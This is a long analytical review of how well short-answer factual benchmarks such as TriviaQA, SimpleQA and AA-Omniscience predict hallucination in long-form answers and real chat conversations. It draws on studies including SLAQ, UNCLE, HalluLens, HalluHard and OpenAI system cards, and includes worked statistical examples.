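Suppose accuracy and the hallucination test have a correlation of 0.80. If each has a correlation of 0.90 with general ability, the correlation between them after controlling for general ability is −0.05, so accuracy adds almost nothing to what general ability already predicts. If each has a correlation of 0.70 with general ability, the correlation after the same control is 0.61. TriviaQA's correlation of 0.798 with new factual questions could therefore reflect mostly knowledge or mostly general ability. General-ability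 scores for the same models would be needed to tell which.

A much broader study suggests that knowledge is hard to separate from other abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 chat models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored too close to mid-ranked models, and four on which scores depended too heavily on the format of the reply. Among the rest, scores on knowledge benchmarks agreed with scores on reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as with one another.

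Desai and colleagues then predicted individual held-out answers, giving each model either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each benchmark. When one benchmark tested knowledge and the other tested reasoning, separate scores were hardly more useful than a combined score, raising the AUROC of the predictions by an average of 0.011.

The study included Natural Questions but neither TriviaQA nor SimpleQA. The other knowledge benchmarks were TruthfulQA and three multiple-choice tests of school, university and medical subjects. Some of those questions require reasoning as well as recall, so the overlap with reasoning benchmarks is unsurprising. Desai and colleagues marked answers to Natural Questions by word overlap and left them out of the analysis of individual answers. Their results give good reason to doubt that a knowledge score measures only knowledge, but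 they did not directly test whether TriviaQA scores predict hallucination. Nor did they remove the effect of general ability, which they suggest future studies should do.

Another finding by Desai and colleagues bears on the evidence from short questions. Among benchmarks of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusing harmful requests, two benchmarks agreed more if they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by a model judge. Being meant to measure the same concept also raised agreement, but half as much (regression coefficients of 0.138 for a shared concept and 0.275 for a shared format). When the researchers classified formats only by whether they used a model judge, a shared concept no longer raised agreement.

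That analysis included no closed-book question sets, so its figures may not apply to them. But TriviaQA, SimpleQA, PreciseWikiQA and the SSP-Bench questions all use short answers graded against a reference, and some of their agreement may come from this shared format. A hallucination test with a different kind of task and grading method is a stricter check of the proxy.

A good proxy can also fail such a check because the other measure is poor. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of automatic hallucination measure, using replies from 37 models for part of the study. Most of the measures correlated weakly with one another, and only GPT-4 as a judge agreed fairly consistently with human verdicts. Some Gemma models, which often declined to answer, scored low on a measure of similarity to the source text but higher when GPT-4 was the judge.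 A low correlation with a single automatic measure is therefore weak evidence against the proxy until someone has compared that measure with human marking.

### A correlation that disappears among the strongest models

Even a high correlation may be useless for choosing between good models. Suppose ten models have these scores on TriviaQA and on a reliable hallucination test, where higher is better on both.

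| Model | Parameters | TriviaQA | Hallucination test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 30 | 22 |
| B | 3 billion | 45 | 31 |
| C | 8 billion | 60 | 43 |
| D | 14 billion | 68 | 52 |
| E | 30 billion | 76 | 60 |
| F | 200 billion | 88 | 77 |
| G | 300 billion | 89 | 70 |
| H | 400 billion | 90 | 75 |
| I | 600 billion | 91 | 79 |
| J | 1 trillion | 92 | 72 |

Across all ten models, the squared differences in rank add up to 20, so rho is 1 − 120/990, or 0.88, which a researcher could fairly report as a strong correlation between TriviaQA and the hallucination score. Among models F to J, the squared differences also add up to 20, but with only five models rho is 1 − 120/120, or zero. All of the correlation comes from the small models and from the gap between them and the large ones. A company that chose J for its TriviaQA score would get the model with the second-worst hallucination score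 of the five.

The SSP-Bench results include an example of this, though not among the very top models. The older leaderboard in that study has an overall hallucination score that includes TriviaQA, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. Across all 24 models listed, the correlation (rho) between that score and the score on the new questions is 0.82 (Deniz and colleagues report 0.71, probably for 20 of them). Rho is only 0.21 among the 13 models in fifth to seventeenth place on the leaderboard, which all scored between 85% and 91% on the new questions.

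The top four models kept their places, with GPT-4o sharing fourth, so the older score still identified the leaders. Adding these four to the next eight brings rho back to 0.62. The correlation depends heavily on which models are compared, so a published figure for models of all sizes cannot be applied to a shortlist of similar ones.

Recalculating the correlation for the shortlist alone does not help much either, because the sample is small. With five models, two unrelated tests will produce a rho of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Someone choosing among five leading models would do better to run the hallucination test itself on each.

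## Testing whether correct short answers predict correct long ones

Quiz questions can be answered in a few words, but chat models often write several paragraphs. When Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA, they said it was an open question whether a model that gives correct short answers can also write long responses full of correct facts. Later work offers a partial answer. A model that can give a fact when asked directly usually states it correctly in a longer answer too. But short-answer scores are a weaker guide to open-ended answers, where the prompt does not determine which facts the model mentions.

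### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Long answers are seldom entirely right or entirely wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by an early ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each biography into short claims, each containing one piece of information, and checked them all against Wikipedia. For example, a sentence saying that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938, when mould killed bacteria in his London laboratory, contains about four claims. Only the year is wrong, so the sentence's precision is about 75%.

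A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check them. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least. Accuracy on short questions also falls for obscure subjects, so gaps in knowledge probably cause errors in both formats.

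Automatic checkers have largely replaced the freelancers. FActScore's checker compares each claim with a Wikipedia page on the subject, and can reject true claims that the page does not mention. For example, in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because that fact is on the film's page but not on Flaherty's.

SAFE (2024) uses Google instead. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, drops irrelevant claims, runs several searches on each remaining claim, and has a language model decide whether the results support it. SAFE was released with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that LongFact has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics.

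*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares both checkers with its own, BAFE, which checks claims against Wikipedia first and searches Google only for those that Wikipedia does not support. Three people with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
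| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

Even the best of these checkers disagreed with people on 11% of claims. It marks fewer than 11% of claims as false in many answers by good models, so a measured precision of 95% is only a rough estimate. Comparisons between models are more reliable, provided the checker makes mistakes equally often on each.

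### Precision and the amount said

A model can raise its precision by making fewer claims. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37. If their precision were equal, GPT-4 would have made about 64% more of both true and false claims.

Evaluations with LongFact usually report F1@K, which combines precision with the amount said. The evaluator chooses *K*, the number of true claims that counts as a full answer. If an answer has *S* supported claims and a precision of *P*, then

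recall@K = *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, and

F1@K = 2 × *P* × recall@K / (*P* + recall@K).

The choice of *K* can change which model scores higher. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all true, and another makes 40, of which 30 are true.

| | Precision | F1@10 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, all true | 100% | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 40 claims, 30 true | 75% | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Bang and colleagues set *K* to 32 in HalluLens, while *FactAlign* (2024) sets it to 100 and asks models for as many details as possible. With either value, the second answer would score higher despite its ten false claims. Anyone studying hallucination should therefore look at precision and the number of claims separately.

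### How small error rates add up

Most long answers can contain a mistake even when the error rate per claim is low. If each claim is correct with probability *p* and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims is entirely correct with probability *pⁿ*.

| Correct per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 60 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 55% |

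Two models that answer 95% and 99% of short questions correctly have similar scores, but if those rates apply independently to each claim in a long answer, the first would write a 20-claim answer without errors 36% of the time and the second 82%. A saturated question set cannot measure this difference well.

At 95% accuracy per claim, a 20-claim answer contains one error on average, whether or not errors are independent. Independence affects how those errors are spread across answers. Suppose a model is always right on half of all topics and right on 90% of claims about the other half. It still averages 95% per claim, but 56% of its 20-claim answers have no errors, compared with 36% if errors were independent. The share is higher because all the errors fall in answers about the second half of topics.

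### The same facts asked alone and in groups of five

The calculation also assumes that a model is as accurate in a long answer as in a short one. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, using a benchmark called SLAQ. They took 600 Wikipedia articles from 15 categories, half among the most viewed and half among the least. OpenAI's o3-mini model wrote five short questions on each article and one long question that asks for all five facts. The researchers checked every item by hand and corrected the 2% that were faulty.

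For one topic, the Punic Wars, the short questions ask when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted altogether, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was, and what he crossed Italy with. The long question asks a model to discuss the wars and cover the same five points.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on the 3,000 short questions and 600 long ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each fact as correct or incorrect. Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right in either format, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions.

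The main result is the rate of agreement, the share of facts that a model got right in both formats or wrong in both. The two wrong answers need not match, so a model counts as consistent if it dates the First Punic War (264–241 BCE) to 264–243 BCE in one format and to 264–241 AD in the other. Agreement was between 73% and 78% for nearly every model, whatever its size. The researchers concluded that this level of consistency is an intrinsic property of modern language models and does not improve with scale.

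The researchers also switched off components of four small models one at a time to find which mattered most for each answer. These components overlapped more between short and long answers for facts that a model got right in both formats than for facts it got right in only one (0.316 against 0.272, where 1 is complete overlap). Measures of this kind predicted which group a fact belonged to about three quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. Models may therefore use stored knowledge somewhat differently in the two formats, although the difference in overlap is small.

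### How much of the agreement is chance

Two sets of marks will often agree even if they are unrelated. If a model gets a share *s* of facts right in short answers and *l* in long ones, the agreement expected by chance is

*sl* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *l*).

The published results are enough to estimate this. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report the share of facts that models got right both times minus the share they got wrong both times, which always equals *s* + *l* − 1. This difference ranged from −0.51 to −0.01, so the two accuracies add up to 49% for the lowest-scoring model and 99% for the highest. The table assumes that the two accuracies are about equal, which barely affects the result, and that both models fall within the reported range of agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

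| | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 63% | 50% |
| Agreement observed | 73–78% | 73–78% |
| Kappa | 0.27–0.41 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Right both times, if agreement is 75% | 12% | 37% |
| Wrong both times, if agreement is 75% | 63% | 38% |

Agreement is well above chance for both models, so short answers do help predict long ones. But for the weaker model, most of the agreement comes from facts it got wrong both times. These repeated errors are evidence of missing knowledge, but they provide little evidence of whether the model can reliably repeat what it knows.

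The table also undermines the conclusion about scale. The same raw agreement is a better result for the more accurate model, because chance accounts for less of it. The 73–78% agreement also cannot be a fixed property of language models. If a model gets 95% of facts right in short answers and 90% in long ones, its short and long answers must agree on at least 85% of them.

For someone who has a short-answer score, it is useful to compare how often the model's long answers correctly state the facts it got right in short form and the facts it got wrong. Suppose the highest-scoring model was right on 52% of short answers and 47% of long ones, and that for 75% of facts its two answers were either both right or both wrong. Its long answers would then correctly state 71% of the facts it got right in short form and 21% of those it got wrong.

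Marking errors probably make the two formats look less consistent than they are. In a check of 500 facts, the judge's marks matched a person's on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its errors in the two formats are unrelated, exactly one of the marks will be wrong for about 12% of facts, which usually turns an agreement into a disagreement. Correcting for this raises the estimated agreement to between 81% and 87%. The correction should be smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake in both formats, for instance because a reference answer is wrong.

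### Why later facts were wrong more often

In SLAQ's long answers, the models got the first fact right 51.3% of the time but the fifth only 30.1% of the time, a fall of about five points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model.

The order of the questions may explain part of the fall. Most of the models scored 30% to 50% when asked each question alone, below the 51.3% for the first fact in a long answer. If position only ever reduced accuracy, the first fact should do no better than a fact asked alone. It seems likely that o3-mini tended to write easier questions first. Putting the five points in random order would separate the effect of difficulty from that of position.

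Some of the failures were omissions rather than false statements. The judge is instructed to mark a fact wrong if the long answer never mentions it, and the models had been asked to be concise. An answer that covers four points correctly and leaves out the fifth is therefore marked wrong on the fifth, even though it contains no hallucination.

Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four correct facts, the fifth was correct 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Accuracy fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong facts in a row. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, in which each success or error makes another more likely.

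Differences between topics could produce the same pattern without any momentum. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, with independent errors within each topic. Four correct facts in a row almost always come from an easier topic, so the next fact is right 60% of the time. After three wrong facts, the topic is probably hard, and the next fact is right 24% of the time. These rates are close to the SLAQ results, and the benchmark deliberately mixes very popular and very obscure articles.

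Under either explanation, errors are not independent. The model in this example gets 40% of facts right on average, so independent errors would make 1% of its five-fact answers entirely correct. The actual figure is 3.9%. The 36% calculated earlier for a 20-claim answer is probably also too low for a model that knows some topics much better than others, though the additional error-free answers will mostly be about topics it knows well.

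### What length does to precision

Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether one error leads to another. They asked GPT-4o, a much stronger model, for biographies of the 183 people from FActScore at five lengths. Precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

In GPT-4o's biographies, the share of false claims rose from 5.5% to 9.5% as the text became five times as long. Assuming the same number of claims per word, the longest version would contain about eight or nine times as many false claims. The model's stored knowledge and its score on any set of short questions were the same throughout, so no such score could have predicted the change.

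The researchers then tested three explanations:

- **Errors spread through the answer.** They altered a fact in the opening sentence of each biography, for example by changing a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue from there. This lowered the precision of the opening sentence by 14 points, but that of the next sentence by only 0.5. Precision over the whole continuation rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.
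- **A long text is harder to continue accurately.** They had GPT-4o write 200 words on a person's career after a passage on the person's early life. Lengthening that passage from 100 to 400 words changed the precision of the career section by only a quarter of a point.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

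Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of well-known facts is the main cause. Min and colleagues had earlier found that claims near the end of a biography were less precise, possibly because widely known facts tend to come first or because early errors lead to later ones. The GPT-4o results favour the first explanation, though a single planted error may not affect later claims in the same way as an error the model makes unprompted.

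The checker may exaggerate the effect. It is more likely to reject obscure true details, which are harder to find on Wikipedia or through Google, and longer answers contain more of them.

Errors in neighbouring claims had a correlation of about 0.1, and errors in claims further apart had almost none. This calculation subtracts each answer's average error rate, which removes differences between topics. The weak correlation that remains fits the view that the runs in SLAQ come mostly from some topics being harder than others, although GPT-4o is far stronger than the SLAQ models and may behave differently.

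Running out of facts cannot explain the fall in accuracy across SLAQ's five positions, because the prompt specifies which facts to give. Running out does matter for open-ended requests, where a longer answer needs more facts. Anyone comparing the precision of two models should ask both for answers of the same length and report how many claims each made.

### Rankings of larger chat models

SLAQ included only small models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, ran a similar comparison on ten chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used Wikidata facts about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases to write more than 20,000 short questions and about 4,000 long ones. A long question names the points to cover, such as a film's director, running time and awards. The table gives precision when answering, which excludes facts on which a model expressed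 uncertainty.

| Model | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 78.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.2% | 70.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.3% | 58.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 47.8% | 48.7% |

Nine of the ten models were 3 to 11 points less precise in long answers than in short ones, but their ranking hardly changed (Spearman's rho of 0.98). The correlation is high partly because the models differ so widely. A clear lead in short answers can still shrink to almost nothing in long ones. The four best models on short questions were spread over 10 points in short answers but only about 3 in long ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 swapped places.

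Yang and colleagues also tested whether models that knew a fact in short answers would state it correctly in long ones. They asked each short question five times and counted a fact as known if the model got it right at least once. The models then stated between 79% and 96% of their known facts correctly in a separate long answer, compared with 86% to 97% in a separate short answer. This is the best evidence in this area for using short answers as a proxy for long ones, because it tracks individual facts across both formats. Models rarely admitted ignorance in either format. In long answers, no model expressed uncertainty about more than 6% of the facts it did not know, although all were instructed to.

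HalluLens gives a less encouraging result for open-ended answers. Besides the short questions of PreciseWikiQA, Bang and colleagues wrote 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. They split the replies of the same 13 chat models into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Their published scores give these rank correlations:

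| Measure on short questions | Rho with precision in long answers | Rho with F1@32 in long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Precision when answering | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With only 13 models, the differences between these four correlations could easily be chance. The true correlation between accuracy and long-answer precision, measured here at 0.49, could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. All four are well below the 0.98 in UNCLE.

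Two models account for much of the mismatch. Claude 3 Haiku ranked tenth for short-answer accuracy but second for precision in long answers. It declined 64% of the short questions, which lowered its accuracy, and its long answers contained relatively few supported claims. Mistral Nemo attempted 99% of the short questions and ranked sixth for accuracy, but last for precision in long answers. Precision in a long answer depends partly on leaving out doubtful details.

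Two models that declined most of the short questions rarely declined the long prompts. Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of the short questions and 9% of the long prompts, and Claude 3 Sonnet declined 57% and 7%. The comparison is uneven because Bang and colleagues left the most obscure topics out of the long prompts, and a model can often say something about a topic without knowing every detail. Still, a low error rate achieved by declining short questions may not carry over to long answers.

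The contrast between UNCLE and HalluLens suggests that models differ more in which facts they include than in how reliably they repeat facts they know. UNCLE fixes the content of the long answer, so the result depends largely on what the model knows, whereas HalluLens lets the model choose the details. The two also differ in their topics, models and checkers, so testing this explanation would require having the same models write both kinds of long answer.

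No study from 2026 appears to have tested whether correct short answers predict correct long ones in the large chat models now in use. The closest, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including SimpleQA, FActScore and LongFact. Within groups of models that had scores on all the same benchmarks, two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the differences in scores. The larger factor was general capability, so one would expect models with high SimpleQA scores to do well on long answers too.

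That is weak evidence about any particular pair of tests. Only 23% of the table is filled in, and the groups with complete scores covered between 4 and 13 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict a missing score to within 4.6 points in half of cases, but 4.6 points of long-form precision is more than the whole effect of length that Zhao and colleagues measured. The question that Wei and colleagues raised is still open for the leading models of late 2026.

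## Comparing the score with errors in real conversations

People seldom ask a chat model standalone trivia questions. They ask for advice, paste in documents, follow up on earlier replies and make mistakes, and the model can often search the web. Gaps in the model's knowledge still cause errors in these conversations, but so do factors that a closed-book test leaves out.

### How a conversation differs from a quiz

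Users often ask questions that assume something false. The British consumer organisation Which? tested AI assistants with such a question about ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account. The question gave the yearly allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. TechRound reports that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot answered confidently without correcting the figure, which could lead someone to break the tax rules. A model can fail this test even if it gives the right allowance when asked for it directly.

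Advice also depends on conditions that a short answer can leave out. Which? found that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without internal border checks. Insurance is legally required only for people who travel on a visa, which UK residents do not need.

Other answers go out of date. When the German broadcaster DW and 21 other media organisations tested assistants on questions about the news, one assistant named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. DW found significant problems in 53% of the answers to its questions and accuracy problems in 29%, so at least 24% had a significant problem other than accuracy.

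A model that knows more facts is not necessarily better at rejecting false premises. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) describes BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recalled considerably more facts than GPT-5.4 on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's closed-book test, but it pushed back on about 45% of the BullshitBench questions, much the same as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation per answer, pushed back on only about 35%, though with 100 questions its difference from GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

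### The case of GPT-5.5

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its accuracy of 57% on AA-Omniscience was the highest of any model. But The Decoder reported a guessing rate of 86%, compared with 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. If partly correct answers are ignored, GPT-5.5 got about 37% of the questions wrong and declined 6%. Gemini's Omniscience Index of 33 implies it got about 55% right and 22% wrong. Opus got at most 36% wrong, whatever its accuracy.

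OpenAI's own test gave a more favourable impression. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a test on anonymised ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, and that its responses contained a factual error 3% less often.

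These findings are consistent because OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, while its guessing rates were compared with those of models from Anthropic and Google. GPT-5.5 also scored 14 points higher than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience, mostly because it recalled more facts.

The guessing rate also matters only when a model lacks a fact, which should happen less often in ordinary conversations than on a test designed to be hard. In this example, the last column is the product of the two before it. Only the guessing rates of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are real, and they may differ in conversation.

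| Model | Facts it cannot state correctly | Guessing rate | Facts it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 90% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5% | 86% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8% | 36% | 2.9% |

GPT-5.5 knows the most, but it makes more errors here than Opus, though fewer than its predecessor. To make as few errors as Opus, it could lack only 42% as many facts as Opus does (36/86).

OpenAI's two percentages differ so much because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. Suppose GPT-5.4 makes 20 claims per response and 5% are false. If errors are independent, 64% of its responses contain at least one false claim. If GPT-5.5 makes 25 claims per response and its rate of false claims is 23% lower, at 3.85%, then 62% of its responses contain at least one, a relative drop of about 3%. On average, a response from GPT-5.5 would contain more correct claims than one from GPT-5.4 but about as many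 false ones (0.96 compared with 1.00).

This example takes "23% more likely to be correct" to mean 23% fewer false claims. Read literally, the phrase means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%, which is possible only if at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims were false. That could be true in conversations chosen for their errors. Under either reading, the share of responses with an error fell only slightly.

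### How OpenAI measures errors in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has used several kinds of prompts for these tests, and the choice has a large effect on the measured rate. For GPT-5.2, it used prompts designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access checked the replies. AIgazine gives the results from that model's system card:

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
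|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Newer was not always better, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts used to test a faster version of ChatGPT's model. One represents ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, another consists of conversations users had flagged, and the third has difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A model with web access checks the responses for factual errors, and OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one error. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly better than GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets, especially the third. OpenAI warns that the rates do not reflect how often errors occur in normal use, because it chose prompts on which models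 were likely to hallucinate.

When testing GPT-5.6 on flagged conversations, OpenAI also began to measure whether the new model repeats the error that the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both still use flagged conversations as the test in their sections on hallucination. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* calls Astra's factuality "state-of-the-art", but Artificial Analysis measured a guessing rate of about 50% for Astra, so the contrast seen with GPT-5.5 remains.

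### What selecting flagged conversations does to the rate

Selecting conversations that contained errors raises the measured error rate, and it can also make a newer model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one are tested on the same 1,000 conversations, and each makes an error in 100 of them, but only 50 conversations contain errors from both. If users flag all 100 of the old model's errors and a developer tests the new model on just those conversations, the new model makes an error in only 50. Errors seem to have halved, although the two models are equally reliable, because the new model's other 50 errors are in conversations that nobody flagged.

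Running the old model again on the flagged conversations makes the comparison fairer, because the old model will get some of them right the second time. But if it still fails on 80 of them, the new model appears to make 38% fewer errors. The size of this bias in OpenAI's tests depends on which earlier models produced the flagged replies. If GPT-5.4 produced many of them, the selection favoured GPT-5.5, and the true reduction in the share of responses with an error may be less than 3%.

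The measure of repeated errors is more exposed to this bias. An old model made all the flagged errors, so a new model can repeat fewer of them simply by making different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are consistent with new errors having replaced some of the old ones, but also with real progress on the errors that users notice most.

Users can flag only the errors they notice. They may flag a wrong date for a family member's favourite film, but they probably won't flag an invented detail from a medical guideline. The flagged set therefore misses many of the errors people are most likely to believe.

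OpenAI also runs a test that avoids this selection. It takes a broad sample of recent conversations, has the new model write a new version of the last reply in each, and has another model label these replies. In this test, fabricated facts appeared more common with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4, the opposite of what the flagged conversations seemed to show. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details had caused false alarms and said it would investigate.

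By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI could compare such a simulation of GPT-5.5 with the model's actual use. The simulated rates of different kinds of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI described the rate of fabricated facts as very low but acknowledged that the judge for this category was less precise than the others, so a small change in that rate is hard to interpret.

The conversations are private, so outsiders cannot repeat any of these tests or check whether the flagged statements were false, how often the judge missed an error, or whether the sample changed between models. OpenAI's description of the flagged test for GPT-5.5 also leaves out whether the model could search the web. The published comparisons are between OpenAI's own models, so they don't show whether ChatGPT makes fewer errors than Claude or Gemini.

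### HalluHard: simulated conversations that outsiders can check

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public test that resembles conversation more closely than a quiz does. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One question is whether a witness may testify that a defendant had said he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. After each of the first two replies, a language model playing the user writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far, so every conversation has three turns.

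The prompts tell the model to cite a source for its factual claims. In the three non-programming subjects, a judge then works in stages:

1. It picks out individual claims that come with a citation. Fan and colleagues sampled up to five per reply.
2. It searches for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It opens web pages and PDFs in full and selects the passages most relevant to the claim.
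4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

In programming, citations are rare, so the judge reads the whole reply and looks for packages or functions that do not exist.

Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two people on about 120 claims from ten replies about research papers. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of citations and on 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about support, which were harder and took them about ten hours. The judge's agreement is good for difficult material, but it comes from very few replies on one subject.

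HalluHard's hallucination rate includes true claims that the cited source does not support. For example, a true claim about a drug counts as a hallucination if the model cites a guideline that does not mention it. This helps explain why GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 53.8% on HalluHard, whereas OpenAI found that only 0.8% of the model's claims were false on ordinary ChatGPT prompts. HalluHard's questions are also much harder.

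In the subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose over the three turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared in later ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that models build on their own mistakes. Follow-up questions may also ask for finer detail, which would raise the rate even if no errors carried over. In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn, which Fan and colleagues attribute to follow-ups that narrowed the task.

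### What web search changes

Web search can make up for much of what a model does not know. GPT-5 scored 49% on SimpleQA from memory in the tests by Kalai and colleagues, while Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for its thinking version with search. Search helped less on HalluHard, as these hallucination rates show:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
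|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.2 had the lower average without search, but Opus did with search. A company that used a closed-book test to choose between them, even one as realistic as HalluHard, could therefore pick the worse model for a product that searches the web. The benefit of search also varied by subject. It did not help GPT-5.2 on legal questions or Opus on programming.

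With search on, most of the remaining failures were claims that the cited source did not support. Question-answering accuracy does not measure this kind of error. On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of incorrect references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still included content that the source did not support. For Opus, search cut that rate from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources explains the gap between the models. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from a link, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias.

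### Does HalluHard rank models as short questions do?

AA-Omniscience results for three of the same models allow a rough comparison. The figures for HalluHard are without search.

| Model | Accuracy on AA-Omniscience | Error rate | Guessing rate | HalluHard hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 88% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 64.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 79.5% |

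Accuracy ranks the three models in the same order as HalluHard, while the guessing rate ranks them in the opposite order. Haiku had the lowest error and guessing rates on short questions but the highest hallucination rate in conversation. The result for invented names was the reverse in HalluLens, where the guessing rate was a good predictor and accuracy was useless.

Three models are too few to support a firm conclusion, since two unrelated tests would rank three models in the same order one time in six. The reasoning settings may also have differed. But the result has a plausible explanation. Haiku did well on the short questions by declining most of those it could not answer, and models rarely say "I don't know" when asked to explain a legal rule. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more often on a separate set of 350 short questions than in long replies. When a model answers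 regardless, its errors depend more on how much it knows than on how often it declines short questions.

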